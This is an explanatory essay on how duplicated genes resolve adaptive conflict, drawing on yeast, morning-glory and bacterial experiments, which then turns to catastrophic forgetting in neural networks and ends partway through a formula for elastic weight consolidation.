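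Chris Hittinger and Sean Carroll investigated how the two genes had diverged. *In Praise of Yeast* (Zimmer, 2007) describes how they replaced parts of *GAL1* with the matching parts of *GAL3* and vice versa, and also exchanged parts with the *K. lactis* gene. They replaced both protein-coding sequences and promoters, the stretches of DNA next to a gene where regulatory proteins bind. They then compared how well the engineered strains and normal yeast reproduced on galactose. Yeast suits this test because researchers can quickly count enough cells to detect very small differences in fitness. The same work in fruit flies would need "a football stadium full of flies", Carroll says in *A gene divided reveals details of natural selection* (Devitt, 2007).

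Hittinger and Carroll concluded that the key changes had occurred in the promoters. *GAL1* is now almost completely off without galactose, and its output can rise a thousandfold when galactose is present. Its promoter has neighbouring binding sites where activator molecules bind cooperatively. The *GAL3* promoter has only one such site, so *GAL3* always has a moderate output, which rises moderately in response to galactose. A shift in the position of the *GAL1* sites around the DNA helix contributed only marginally to fitness.

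These patterns suggest why one gene could not do both jobs well. The cell needs the sensor before galactose arrives so that it can detect the sugar. It needs the enzyme only afterwards, and then in large amounts. If one gene makes a protein that does both jobs, a promoter that shuts off the enzyme also removes the sensor. According to Zimmer, *K. lactis* grows better on galactose with the *GAL1* promoter of baker's yeast, and the conflict explains why it never evolved such a promoter.

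This is good evidence for the first prediction and reasonable evidence for the other two. Its main weakness is that *K. lactis* is used as a proxy for the ancestor, although its lineage has been evolving for as long as that of baker's yeast.

Biologists at first assumed that the differences between the two proteins, as opposed to their promoters, had accumulated by drift. Lavy, Yanagida and Tawfik (2016), in *Gal3 Binds Gal80 Tighter than Gal1 Indicating Adaptive Protein Changes Following Duplication*, tested this by replacing the coding sequence of *GAL3* with that of *GAL1* while keeping the *GAL3* promoter. The altered yeast took longer to start growing after a switch to galactose, with up to 2.5-fold differences in cell mass early on. Gal3 also bound the repressor more than ten times as tightly as Gal1 did, because it attached faster and detached more slowly. Lavy and colleagues infer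 that changes in regulation came first and that useful changes in the protein followed. The comparison shows that the difference between the proteins matters to the yeast, but some of that difference may have arisen because Gal1 lost affinity for the repressor once Gal3 took over as the sensor.

The division also took a very long time. *Ongoing resolution of duplicate gene functions shapes the diversification of a metabolic network* compared baker's yeast with its relative *Saccharomyces uvarum*, which inherited the same pair. Deleting *GAL3* delays the growth of baker's yeast on galactose by several days but delays *S. uvarum* by only a few hours, apparently because its *GAL1* can still act as a sensor. Giving the *S. uvarum* mutant the *GAL1* promoter from baker's yeast produced most of the long delay. Replacing the coding sequence had a smaller effect. The *S. uvarum* *GAL3* also still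 encodes a working galactokinase, and baker's yeast grew well on galactose when this gene replaced its own *GAL1*.

Much of the separation in baker's yeast must therefore have happened after these two species diverged, within roughly the last ten million years. By then, the two genes had survived for most of 100 million years with overlapping functions. The near-complete division in baker's yeast can't explain why both genes were originally kept, though a partial division or an advantage from dosage may explain it.

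### The dispute over DFR

The evidence from morning glories is harder to interpret. The gene *DFR* encodes dihydroflavonol-4-reductase, an enzyme that plants use to make anthocyanins, the pigments behind many red, purple and blue flowers. The common morning glory has three copies, *DFR-A*, *DFR-B* and *DFR-C*, within about 17,000 bases of DNA. One duplication produced *DFR-B* and the ancestor of *DFR-A* and *DFR-C*, and that ancestor later duplicated. In a 2008 paper, Des Marais and his doctoral supervisor, Mark Rausher, presented this history as a case of escape from adaptive conflict.

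Des Marais first looked for positive selection, which favours new amino acids over old ones. On the branch that leads from the first duplication to the ancestor of *DFR-A* and *DFR-C*, he inferred 18 mutations that changed an amino acid and none that were silent. In this gene, changes at 779 of 1,056 sites would alter the protein. If selection had ignored them, the probability that all 18 mutations would fall on such sites is

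(779/1,056)^18 ≈ 0.004

so chance is an unlikely explanation. *DFR-B* had no such excess. Its ratio of amino-acid changes to silent ones was statistically indistinguishable from that of unduplicated *DFR* genes, which are under purifying selection.

He then had bacteria produce the enzymes and measured their activity on five substrates. Enzymes from tomato and *Evolvulus*, a morning-glory relative with one *DFR* gene, represented the state before duplication, and those from the common morning glory and field bindweed represented the state after it. Compared with the single-copy enzymes, DFR-B was 7.9, 6.1 and 4.6 times as active on three of the substrates and 1.4 times as active on the other two. DFR-A and DFR-C had almost no activity on any of them.

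Des Marais argued that both copies had adapted after the first duplication. The sequence test supports this for the ancestor of *DFR-A* and *DFR-C*, and the enzyme measurements support it for *DFR-B*, where a statistical test might miss a few mutations with large effects. The improvement in DFR-B would mean that something had constrained the single-copy enzyme. He suggested that the constraint was a second function, which *DFR-A* and *DFR-C* later took over, but he couldn't identify that function.

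Changes at one amino acid position fit this account well. Nearly all known DFR enzymes in flowering plants have asparagine at position 133, in the pocket that holds the substrate. Aspartate replaced it in an ancestor of the morning glory and tomato families, and the single-copy enzymes that Des Marais tested still have aspartate and work relatively poorly. *DFR-B* regained asparagine after the duplication. Perhaps the enzyme lost asparagine when it acquired the unknown function and regained it when another copy took over that function.

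A simpler possibility is that DFR-B never changed much and the single-copy enzymes of tomato and *Evolvulus* lost activity independently. Des Marais tested this by reconstructing the likely activity of ancestral enzymes from living species. The reconstruction placed the decline in activity on two of the substrates before the morning-glory duplication, which supports his proposed order of events.

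*Evidence for escape from adaptive conflict?* (2009) contains an objection by Todd Barkman and Jianzhi Zhang and a reply by Des Marais and Rausher. Barkman and Zhang pointed out that the experiment used equal volumes of bacterial extract without measuring how much enzyme each contained. Bacteria can differ by several orders of magnitude in how much of a foreign protein they make, and an earlier study had found very different yields for different DFR enzymes. DFR-B might therefore have seemed better only because its extract contained more enzyme.

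Comparing substrates solves only part of this problem. More enzyme would raise the activity on every substrate by the same factor, so it can't explain why one activity rose 7.9-fold and another 1.4-fold. The enzyme's relative activity on different substrates must have changed. But if the DFR-B extract contained 7.9 times as much enzyme as the others, its activity per molecule would be unchanged on one substrate and about 80 per cent lower on two others, which is a loss of function with no improvement. Barkman and Zhang also noted that DFR-A and DFR-C, which did have the signature of positive selection, had not improved on any ancestral substrate.

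Des Marais and Rausher replied that the missing measurement probably did not invalidate their conclusion about DFR-B. They may be right, but since they said only "probably", the central measurement remains in doubt, and the second function is still unknown. Des Marais had himself suggested that DFR-A and DFR-C might have folded badly in the bacteria or needed a different acidity, in which case the tests would have missed their true activity. Even if the figures for DFR-B are right, a 1.4-fold rise on two of the substrates is less than a second unspecialized copy would have supplied.

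*DFR* is thus a plausible case, but none of the three predictions has firm support. Biologists still cite it as an example of the model, as Castellanos, Wickramasinghe and Betrán (2024) do in *The roles of gene duplications in the dynamics of evolutionary conflicts*.

### Reconstructed maltases and an antifreeze protein

The yeast and morning-glory studies both used living relatives in place of an extinct ancestor. Voordeckers and colleagues instead reconstructed ancestral proteins in a family of yeast enzymes that break down sugars. Laboratory yeast has seven of these enzymes, whose genes all descend from one ancestral gene through repeated duplication. Two, Mal12 and Mal32, act on maltose and similar sugars, while the other five, Ima1 to Ima5, act on isomaltose and similar sugars.

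The researchers compared the amino-acid sequences of 50 such enzymes from different yeasts, worked out their family tree and calculated the most likely sequence at each branching point. They then synthesized the ancestral proteins and used the ratio k_cat/K_m to measure how efficiently each one broke down different sugars. Here k_cat is the number of sugar molecules one enzyme molecule can convert per second when it has all the sugar it can handle, and K_m is the sugar concentration at which it works at half its top speed. Because k_cat is a rate per enzyme molecule, more protein in the sample doesn't raise the result, so the objection to the *DFR* measurements does not apply.

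The oldest ancestral enzyme was a generalist that acted mainly, though weakly, on maltose-like sugars and had a trace of activity on isomaltose-like ones. The gene for a later ancestor, ancMal-Ima, duplicated. One line then became significantly better at maltose-like sugars and worse at isomaltose-like ones, and the other line did the reverse. Between the oldest ancestor and modern Mal12, k_cat for maltose doubled and K_m fell to a third, so efficiency on that sugar rose about sixfold. Mal12's activity on isomaltose is too low to measure. Statistical tests also detected positive selection on amino acids near the pocket that holds the sugar.

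This case satisfies the first and third predictions better than *DFR* does, but the results on the second are mixed. The enzyme improved on every sugar tested between the oldest ancestor and ancMal-Ima, so at that stage a mutation could help one function without harming the other. In the trade-off example, the early enzyme was still below the curve. The conflict became visible only later, and some of Mal12's sixfold gain may date from before then.

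The weaker function, breaking down isomaltose, was also barely measurable in AncMal-Ima before the split. AncMal-Ima's descendant in the Ima line could break down isomaltose but no longer maltose. A biologist could reasonably call this change the gain of a new function. Voordeckers and colleagues conclude that the family combines features of neofunctionalization, subfunctionalization and selection for gene dosage.

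Several findings support these reconstructed sequences, although any reconstruction is a best guess. Different statistical models predicted the same amino acids closest to the active site. One position there, 279, remained uncertain in two of the ancestors, so the researchers made both versions, and their conclusions held for either. The yeast *Lodderomyces elongisporus* provides an independent check, because its only enzyme of this family has the same broad, weak activity as the reconstructed ancestor.

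Another possible escape from conflict began with a weak side activity. Antarctic eelpouts survive in freezing seawater with the help of a protein that binds to ice crystals and stops them from growing. According to *The Spruce Budworm Genome* (Béliveau, Gagné and colleagues, 2022), the accepted view is that this protein comes from the gene for sialic acid synthase, an enzyme whose ancestral form could already bind ice slightly. After the gene duplicated, selection improved the ice binding in one copy. In 2010, Deng and colleagues presented the protein as a case of escape from adaptive conflict. The ancestral activity meets the first prediction, but neofunctionalization that started from a weak activity would also improve one copy. To tell the two apart, biologists would need to know whether the synthase had improved as well.

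### Msn2 and Msn4

Adaptive conflict can also arise when a protein has only one function. Castellanos and colleagues describe conflicts between the sexes, in which a gene variant helps males but harms females. A duplicate that is active only in the male germ line, the cells that give rise to sperm, can resolve such a conflict by evolving to suit males without affecting females.

In yeast, the conflict can lie in how a cell controls the amount of a protein. Msn2 and Msn4, paralogs from the whole-genome duplication, are transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA and switch on other genes. Both activate genes that protect the cell from stress. *Resolving noise–control conflict by gene duplication* (Chapal, Mintzer and colleagues, 2019) found no differences between their targets. In fast-growing cells, deleting *MSN2* greatly weakened the response to stress, while deleting *MSN4* had little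 effect. When the researchers exchanged the two promoters, these effects were reversed, and Msn4 switched on the same genes as Msn2 normally does, almost as strongly. The two proteins also entered the nucleus at the same moments in individual cells.

The conflict is between responding strongly to the environment and keeping expression noise low. Expression noise is the random variation between genetically identical cells in how much of a protein they contain. Highly responsive genes tend to be noisy, partly because many regulatory proteins control them and random changes in any of these affect the output. A promoter flexible enough for large changes in expression also tends to be less steady.

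Chapal and colleagues tested how the amount of Msn2 affects cells by making 50 strains that lacked *MSN4* and produced Msn2 at different levels. Cells with more Msn2 recovered sooner from hydrogen peroxide, but those with more than the normal level grew more slowly when there was no stress. Reducing Msn2 below the normal level, or removing it, did not measurably speed up growth.

The researchers then replaced the *MSN2* promoter with six others that produced a similar average amount of Msn2 but with more noise. Growth slowed in four of the six strains, and the noisier the output, the longer the cells took to recover from hydrogen peroxide. A steady amount of Msn2 is therefore useful in itself. But the best amount depends on conditions, since protection matters more as food runs out, and a gene with a steady output can't easily adjust.

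The two copies now have opposite patterns of expression. The amount of Msn2 protein varies unusually little between cells. Of the 250 yeast proteins closest to it in abundance, only one varies less. The number of *MSN2* RNA transcripts per cell follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. This is the least variation possible for a gene whose transcripts appear and decay at random at constant rates. Msn2 also stays at the same level as a culture becomes crowded and runs short of nutrients. *MSN4* expression varies widely between cells and responds to conditions, with very little protein during fast growth and much more as the culture becomes crowded.

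Related yeasts with a single version of the gene regulate it in response to the environment. Since the duplication, this response has become stronger in *MSN4* and has largely disappeared in *MSN2*. Chapal and colleagues infer that one gene could not have combined low noise with responsiveness. They base this on the general link between the two in yeast genes and did not test every possible promoter. With two genes, the cell can have both. While it grows fast, Msn2 makes up nearly all of the combined supply of the two proteins, so noise in *MSN4* hardly affects the total. When conditions worsen, Msn4 provides the increase.

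## Experiments on whether a new enzyme function needs a second gene

An enzyme's weak side activity may not matter to an organism until the organism's surroundings change or it loses another enzyme that did the same work. Biologists can make the side activity matter in bacteria by deleting the gene for that other enzyme, then watch whether the population recovers by changing one of its remaining genes or by copying one.

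### Innovation, amplification and divergence

In 2007 Ulfar Bergthorsson, Dan Andersson and John Roth proposed a model in which new genes begin as side activities. In the first stage, innovation, a side activity becomes useful but is too weak to meet the cell's needs, so a cell that makes more of the enzyme grows faster. The second stage is amplification. The most common way to make more of the enzyme is to duplicate the gene, according to UC Davis' *Evolution of new genes captured*. Recombination between neighbouring copies can then raise their number well beyond two. In the third stage, divergence, a mutation improves the side activity in one copy. The cell then needs fewer copies and can lose the inferior ones without harm, leaving two paralogs, one for each function.

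Suppose one copy of a gene supplies 5 per cent of the side activity the cell needs, so twenty copies supply all of it. If a mutation makes one copy ten times as active, that copy supplies 50 per cent and ten others supply the rest, so the remaining nine are surplus.

The model avoids Ohno's dilemma because every copy benefits the cell before a useful mutation occurs. In the example, a cell that loses one of its 20 copies makes 5 per cent less of a scarce product, so selection opposes the loss. A useful mutation is also more likely because it can occur in any of the 20 copies. Selection relaxes only after one copy has improved, and only on the unimproved copies.

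Bacteria also use extra gene copies temporarily. *Escherichia coli* can resist the antibiotic trimethoprim by duplicating *folA*, the gene for the enzyme that the drug blocks. *Proteostasis modulates gene dosage evolution in antibiotic-resistant bacteria* describes the increase in gene copies as a rapid but transient response.

### One gene for two amino acids

The first laboratory test of the whole sequence used two enzymes of the bacterium *Salmonella enterica*. HisA, encoded by the gene *hisA*, carries out one step in making the amino acid histidine, and TrpF, encoded by *trpF*, carries out one step in making tryptophan. Both perform the same kind of rearrangement, on molecules that share a sugar but have different groups attached to it.

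Näsvall, Sun and colleagues (2012), in *Real-Time Evolution of New Genes by Innovation, Amplification, and Divergence*, used a strain without *trpF*, which normally needs added tryptophan to grow. They gave it a *hisA* gene with two mutations, one that repeated three amino acids and one that replaced a single amino acid. The resulting enzyme could help make both histidine and tryptophan, but did neither well. They placed the gene at a genome site prone to amplification, under a promoter that kept it always on, and grew the bacteria without histidine or tryptophan, so every cell depended on this one gene to make both.

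Cells with more copies of the gene took over, some reaching 20 copies, according to Uppsala University's *Evolution of new genes in the laboratory in real time* (2012). Later mutations made some copies better at the histidine reaction, others better at the tryptophan reaction, and a few better at both. The process took fewer than 3,000 generations, or about a year.

This experiment is much more direct evidence for an escape from adaptive conflict than the yeast and morning-glory studies, because the researchers knew exactly what the ancestral gene was. But they chose an ancestor that was poor at both functions and a site that made copying easy. The experiment shows that duplication can produce two specialists this way, but it is weaker evidence of how often this would happen in bacteria that started with normal genes.

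### How HisA loses its old function

The specialists' success suggested a strong trade-off between the two activities. In *Mutational Pathways and Trade-Offs Between HisA and TrpF Functions*, Lundin, Näsvall and Andersson (2020) measured this trade-off by randomly mutating the normal *hisA* gene. They put about 22,000 mutants into bacteria without *trpF* and looked for cells that could grow without tryptophan. They found 73, of which 62 had lost all HisA activity.

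Some of these genes had several mutations, so the researchers tested each mutation separately. These tests and earlier work identified 16 mutations that each produce TrpF activity. Thirteen of them abolish HisA activity, and only three preserve both activities. The researchers estimated that about 1 per cent of the amino-acid replacements in their collection could produce TrpF activity. HisA can therefore gain the new function fairly easily, but it usually loses the old one in the process.

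The enzyme's structure may explain this. HisA holds its usual substrate partly with a pocket that binds a phosphate group. Free phosphate can also bind in this pocket, where its negative charge repels TrpF's negatively charged substrate. A mutation that disrupts the pocket would probably let TrpF's substrate in but weaken HisA's hold on its usual substrate.

Lundin and colleagues then put 12 of the 16 mutants through three more rounds of random mutation, choosing the largest colonies each time. TrpF activity generally rose, but by the end no variant had any HisA activity left, even in the three lineages that began with both functions. The particular mutations that improved TrpF activity caused this loss. General damage from random mutations doesn't explain it, because HisA tolerates most of them well.

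The bacteria in these rounds received histidine, so losing HisA did not harm them. They were in much the same position as a network in plain fine-tuning. The experiment shows which mutations are available, but not which of them would survive if the cell still needed the old function. Choosing the largest colonies may also have missed mutations that gave smaller improvements with milder side effects.

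The trade-off also appeared in the other direction. When the researchers took nine mutants that had lost HisA activity and selected for its return, most changed back to the original amino acid. Four lineages regained the activity through a different change, but three of these lost TrpF activity and one kept both.

The effect of a damaging mutation also depends on how much of the enzyme the cell makes. A cell that makes a lot may have activity to spare, so a mutation can weaken the old function without slowing growth. Lundin and colleagues found that strong expression often hid part of the damage. They concluded that an enzyme is freer to change if the cell can make more of it, and that a second gene is more likely to be needed when the trade-off between the old and new functions is strong and extra expression does little to offset it.

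### Starting from unmodified genes

Näsvall and Abdalaal (2026), in *Experimental evolution reveals bifunctional genetic solutions to loss of trpF*, repeated the search without the conditions that had favoured copying. They deleted *trpF* from *Salmonella* but left all the other relevant genes unaltered, with their normal locations and regulation. One of these was *trpA*, whose product works at a later step in making tryptophan.

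The medium contained no histidine and only a little tryptophan. In each cycle the bacteria grew normally until the tryptophan ran out, and then only mutants that could make tryptophan kept growing. The researchers then moved a small sample to fresh medium. They followed 8 populations for about 430 generations in a first experiment and 48 populations for 85 generations in a second. Half of the 48 were mutators, strains with a defective DNA repair gene and therefore a high mutation rate.

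| Populations | Number | Growth restored | Through *hisA* | Through *trpA* | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second experiment, normal mutation rate | 24 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Second experiment, mutators | 24 | 21 | 9 | 11 | 1 |

In total, 34 of the 56 populations regained growth without added tryptophan, 32 of them through mutations in *hisA* or *trpA*. The researchers confirmed that putting these mutations into the original strain was enough to restore growth. The two *hisA* populations in the first experiment had spontaneously become mutators before their *hisA* mutations appeared, so every *hisA* mutation that restored growth arose at a high mutation rate.

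All of the successful *hisA* genes had the same replacement at amino acid 18, one of the three mutations that had left both functions intact in the 2020 study. The mutation that Lundin and colleagues had found most often, at amino acid 176, destroys HisA activity and never appeared in this experiment. The most likely reason is that these bacteria had to make their own histidine, so purifying selection removed the more common mutations that produce the new function.

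Keeping both functions could still slow growth. All the *hisA* mutants grew more slowly than normal bacteria when tryptophan was present, and further mutations that improved growth without tryptophan slowed growth with it even more. But 6 of the 10 *trpA* mutants tested grew as well as normal bacteria when the researchers supplied a working *trpF* gene, which made growth depend on how well TrpA performed its original function.

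The most common solution, in 16 populations, was a repeat of seven bases early in *trpA*. Because cells read genes three bases at a time, the repeat shifts the reading of everything after it, and the cell should produce only a useless fragment of 83 amino acids. Näsvall and Abdalaal suspect that ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machinery, sometimes slip by one base and return to the correct reading, which would yield a full-length protein with a short altered stretch. They built a gene that encodes this protein without a slip, and it also supported growth, but less well than the mutant did, so slipping doesn't fully explain the mutant's growth. They could not entirely rule out that contamination had spread the mutation between cultures, though the populations shared no other mutations that would suggest this.

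Their earlier work with *hisA* had produced a clearer example of one gene making two proteins. Replacing one amino acid gave HisA the TrpF activity but abolished its own. A second mutation, in a molecule that matches codons to amino acids, made the cell sometimes insert a different amino acid at that position. This version of the protein had HisA activity, so a single copy of the gene supplied a specialized protein for each activity.

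In the 2026 study, the researchers found only one population with extra copies of a gene that had taken on the new function, a mutator with about eight copies of a region around *hisA*. All the copies had the same two mutations, so they had not begun to specialize, and no normal copy remained. But for 13 of the 34 recovered populations, the researchers identified the mutation by sequencing only *hisA* and *trpA*, which would not reveal identical extra copies. They also note that duplications could have arisen and been lost before the experiment ended. Duplication was clearly unnecessary for the new function, but it may have been somewhat more common than one case in 34.

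Näsvall and Abdalaal measured growth and did not test the enzymes directly. The simplest explanation for their results is that HisA and TrpA gained TrpF activity. Earlier biochemical work supports this explanation, but these experiments do not prove it.

### Why the results differ

The two evolution experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | 2012 experiment | 2026 experiments |
|---|---|---|
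| Starting gene | Mutant *hisA*, weak at both functions | Normal *hisA* and *trpA* |
| Location and expression | Site prone to amplification, always on | Normal site and regulation |
| Need for the new function | Continuous | Only after the added tryptophan ran out |
| Duration | Up to 3,000 generations | 85 or 430 generations |
| Main outcome | Many copies, then mostly specialists | Single genes with two functions |

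The effect of extra copies depended on the starting gene. If the gene encodes a mutant enzyme that is weak at both jobs, extra copies help immediately by producing more of it. Normal HisA has no detectable TrpF activity, so copying its gene doesn't help until a mutation creates some. The 2026 study covers this earlier stage, which the 2012 study skipped.

A gene's location and regulation affected how easily extra copies arose and how much the cell needed them. Cells with normal regulation may be able to increase a gene's expression when its product runs short, which would give them some of the benefit of amplification without the extra copies.

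The intermittent selection probably also worked against extra gene copies. Extra DNA burdens a cell, and eight copies gave a cell no benefit while tryptophan was available. Näsvall and Abdalaal suggest that such cells would become rarer in this phase of every cycle. They also argue that alternating conditions favour a gene that meets both needs tolerably over one that meets a single need very well.

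The choice of gene mattered too, because *trpA* offered a weaker trade-off than *hisA*. TrpA also works in a complex with another protein, TrpB, which might make a second copy of *trpA* less useful. When the researchers added a normal *trpA* gene to the two-function mutants, it failed to restore growth, possibly because the normal protein competed with the mutant one for TrpB. They had to supply extra *trpB* as well. Such interference isn't unusual, according to a review by Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*. The review cites a scan of a four-part protein in which about 6 per cent of harmful mutations also disrupted the second copy.

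No one has varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. A useful next experiment would be to leave the two-function *hisA* genes from 2026 in their normal place and grow the bacteria with no tryptophan for several thousand generations.

### A weak-link enzyme in *E. coli*

All three *Salmonella* studies concentrated on the genes that might acquire the new function. Morgenthaler, Kinney and colleagues also looked at the rest of the genome in *Mutations that improve efficiency of a weak-link enzyme are rare* (2019). They deleted *argC*, a gene *E. coli* needs to make the amino acid arginine. The enzyme ProA, which normally helps make proline, can also weakly catalyze the missing reaction. Replacing one amino acid in ProA makes it about 22 times as efficient at the arginine reaction, but about 2,000 times less efficient at the proline reaction. The bacteria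 can then grow, but slowly, with the altered ProA as the weak link in arginine production.

The researchers let eight populations evolve for 470 to 1,000 generations. As the model predicts, every population had at least six copies of the *proA* gene by generation 300. Growth became about three times as fast. But only one population acquired a mutation that improved the enzyme, raising its efficiency at the arginine reaction 3.6-fold. That population's copy number fell from about seven to three, which also fits the model.

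The other seven populations sped up without a better enzyme. Every population had mutations that increased production of ArgB, the enzyme that makes the weak link's substrate, so that more material reached the bottleneck. Six populations had mutations in *carB*, most of which disabled a brake on the production of a molecule needed at a later step. (Another early mutation, which all eight shared, merely corrected a known defect of this laboratory strain.)

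The improvement in ProA was rare, although on its own it raised the original strain's growth rate by 75 per cent, compared with 36 to 61 per cent for the *argB* mutations and at most 54 per cent for the *carB* mutations. It was probably rare because few changes improve an enzyme's active site, while many can disable an inhibitory control. Three of the four *carB* mutations tested reduced fitness in bacteria with normal arginine production. These mutations thus damaged a control that the cell would need again once it had a good enzyme.

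The experiment also led to a revision of the model's amplification stage. The model originally held that different copies could collect different useful mutations, and that recombination would then bring them together. Morgenthaler and colleagues calculated that this is unlikely. With ten copies, a mutation arises in one of them about once in 100,000 to 1 million cell divisions, whereas recombination between the copies occurs about once in 100. An improved copy can therefore replace all the others long before a second useful mutation appears in another copy. In the population with the better enzyme, all three remaining copies had the new mutation.

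This result doesn't rule out specialists, because the medium contained proline. The bacteria didn't need ProA's old function, so selection didn't favour a copy that preserved it. In the 2012 experiment, the bacteria had to make both amino acids, so selection could keep two kinds of copy in the same cell.

Another drawback of amplification is that it usually copies neighbouring genes too. In a follow-up on one of the eight populations, *Amplicon Remodeling and Genomic Mutations Drive Population Dynamics after Segmental Amplification*, Morgenthaler, Fritts and Copley (2021) found that the most common lineage had at first amplified a stretch of 144,000 bases. One group of descendants later replaced this with multiple copies of a region of only 4,900 bases, which returned 150 genes to their normal number. Another group acquired a deletion in the repeated stretch and then lost every copy that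 still had the deleted part, which left it without 111 genes that *E. coli* normally has. These cells grew well in the laboratory medium but would almost certainly do worse elsewhere.

### An intermediate stage or a lasting solution

The innovation-amplification-divergence model begins with a gene that has two functions, so the single-gene solutions of 2026 don't contradict it and could be the stage before duplication. This is quite plausible for *hisA*, since the mutants with the new function grew more slowly and a second copy could relieve the conflict between the two functions. Eighty-five generations were probably too few to test this. Seven of the eight *proA* populations had no improved copy even after several hundred generations, although they had many copies of the gene.

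There is less reason to expect a second gene for *trpA*. The six mutants with no measurable loss of the old function show little sign of a conflict between the old and new functions that duplication could resolve. As in the earlier trade-off example, a second copy would mainly raise the dosage, which a change in regulation might also do.

A two-function gene can also last a long time in nature. *Streptomyces coelicolor* and the tuberculosis bacterium have a single enzyme, PriA, that does the work of both HisA and TrpF. Biologists think PriA evolved from HisA after these bacteria's ancestors lost *trpF*, the same loss the researchers imposed on *Salmonella*. Lundin and colleagues point out that *Streptomyces* does not regulate its amino acid production. Constantly high expression may have compensated for a mediocre enzyme while both of its activities improved.

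Bacteria may also have a suitable second gene long before they need it. Toll-Riera, San Millan and colleagues (2016), in *The Genomic Basis of Evolutionary Innovation in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, grew 380 populations of the bacterium on 95 carbon sources. Some required a new metabolic ability, while others only favored improvements to an existing one. Mutations in genes that already had a duplicate were common in the first case but not in the second. Counting only new duplications would miss this contribution from old ones.

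## Why training on a new task erases an old one

Plain fine-tuning has no loss term that protects old abilities, but they don't necessarily get worse as a result. Bacteria can carry a gene they don't need for many generations before a mutation damages it, and a network might likewise keep weights that the new task doesn't use. Networks usually lose old abilities much faster than that because a training step that lowers the loss on the new task can raise the loss on the old one.

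### What one training step does to the old loss

Let g_old and g_new be the gradients of the old and new losses at the current weights. One step on the new task changes the weights by −ηg_new. A Taylor expansion, which estimates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there, gives the effect on the old loss:

change in L_old ≈ −η g_old·g_new + ½η² g_newᵀ H_old g_new

The first term depends on the slope of the old loss. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product g_old·g_new is positive and the step also improves the old task, but if they point in opposite directions, the step makes it worse.

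The second term depends on the curvature of the old loss, given by the Hessian, H_old. This table of second derivatives describes how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. The term is large when the step goes in a direction in which the old loss curves steeply upwards.

With a learning rate of 0.001, η² is one millionth, so the slope term would normally be much larger than the η² term. But a network that has learned the old task well is near a minimum of the old loss, where g_old, and therefore the slope term, is almost zero. At a minimum, the old loss also doesn't curve downwards in any direction, so a small step on the new task can at best leave it unchanged.

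The damage also grows faster than the number of steps. The first step moves the weights to a point where the old loss slopes upward, so each further step in the same direction raises it by more than the last. If a whole training run moves the weights by Δ, the old loss rises by about ½ΔᵀH_oldΔ, so ten equal steps in one direction do 100 times the damage of one.

*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) used this expansion to relate forgetting to the curvature at the old minimum and the distance the weights move. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applied it to models fine-tuned on one task after another. Tasks that ended in a flatter minimum were forgotten less, in a statistical fit that accounted for 85 per cent of the variation.

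Forgetting is so severe partly because training on a new task tends to move the weights in directions where the old loss curves sharply. In a large network, these are only a tiny fraction of the possible directions, so a random change would almost entirely miss them. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 10 per cent of the update, measured by squared length, lay in the 0.06 per cent of directions with the sharpest curvature, more than 150 times the share expected by chance. This alignment made forgetting about a thousand times worse than random changes of the same size would have. The slope term captured little of the rise in the old loss and sometimes predicted an improvement, while the curvature term matched the rise well, especially early in training.

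The alignment appeared even when the network learned to classify photographs and then to judge the sentiment of sentences, so similar data can't be the whole explanation. Peng and colleagues attribute it to the weights learned on the old task. Training tends to produce layers that pass signals mainly along a few directions. The new task's gradients pass through the same layers, which largely confines them to the directions the old task depends on. The researchers' proof covers only simplified networks without nonlinear steps, where the strong alignment appears once the network has at least two layers.

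According to *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024), a network near its old minimum avoids forgetting only if its updates follow directions in which the loss on the earlier tasks is flat. Sometimes training misses a flat direction that would also lead to a solution of the new task, and sometimes no such direction exists.

### True conflict and avoidable forgetting

In a true conflict, no setting of the weights serves both tasks. Suppose a network has a single weight w. Task A needs w = 1 and task B needs w = −1, with losses

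L_A = ½(w − 1)² and L_B = ½(w + 1)²

After training on A, w is 1. The gradient of B's loss there is 2, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves w to 0.8 and raises A's loss from 0 to 0.02. This increase equals the curvature term, ½ × 0.1² × 2². Training on B alone ends at w = −1, where A's loss is 2. Training on both tasks equally ends instead at w = 0, with a loss of 0.5 on each.

Forgetting is avoidable if some setting serves both tasks but training on the new one doesn't find it. Suppose a network has two weights. Task A needs θ₁ = 1, and task B needs θ₁ + θ₂ = −1:

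L_A = ½(θ₁ − 1)² and L_B = ½(θ₁ + θ₂ + 1)²

After learning A, the network is at (1, 0). Both weights contribute equally to B's sum, so training on B lowers them by equal amounts and ends at (0, −1). B's loss is then zero, but A's has risen to 0.5. The point (1, −2) would have solved both tasks. Training on B alone does not lead there, because B's loss is also zero at (0, −1), which is closer to the start (1.41 away, compared with 2).

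A retention signal has very different effects in the two examples. If training minimizes L_B + λL_A, any positive λ eventually brings the two-weight network to (1, −2), with no loss on either task. The one-weight network ends at

w = (λ − 1)/(λ + 1)

so λ only decides which task does worse. At λ = 3, w is 0.5, and the losses are 0.125 on A and 1.125 on B.

If a network trained on both tasks together does as well on each as a network trained on that task alone, the forgetting was avoidable. McCloskey and Cohen's network passed this test, since it learned both lists when they trained it on both together.

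Forgetting resembles adaptive conflict in a gene only when two tasks need different values of the same weight. A second weight could resolve the conflict, with a gate to choose between the two, much as duplication lets each copy of a gene serve one function.

Avoidable forgetting resembles the decay of a gene function that is no longer under selection. When the bacteria received histidine, all of Lundin and colleagues' *hisA* lineages ended without HisA activity, although some mutations could have preserved it. But random mutations can damage any part of an unused gene, whereas a plain gradient step changes only weights that affect the new loss. If task B did not depend on θ₁, training on B would leave θ₁ at 1 indefinitely.

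### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known early remedy is a retention signal based on curvature. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, called it elastic weight consolidation, because it pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring. The springs are stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task. While the network learns task B, training minimizes

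L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

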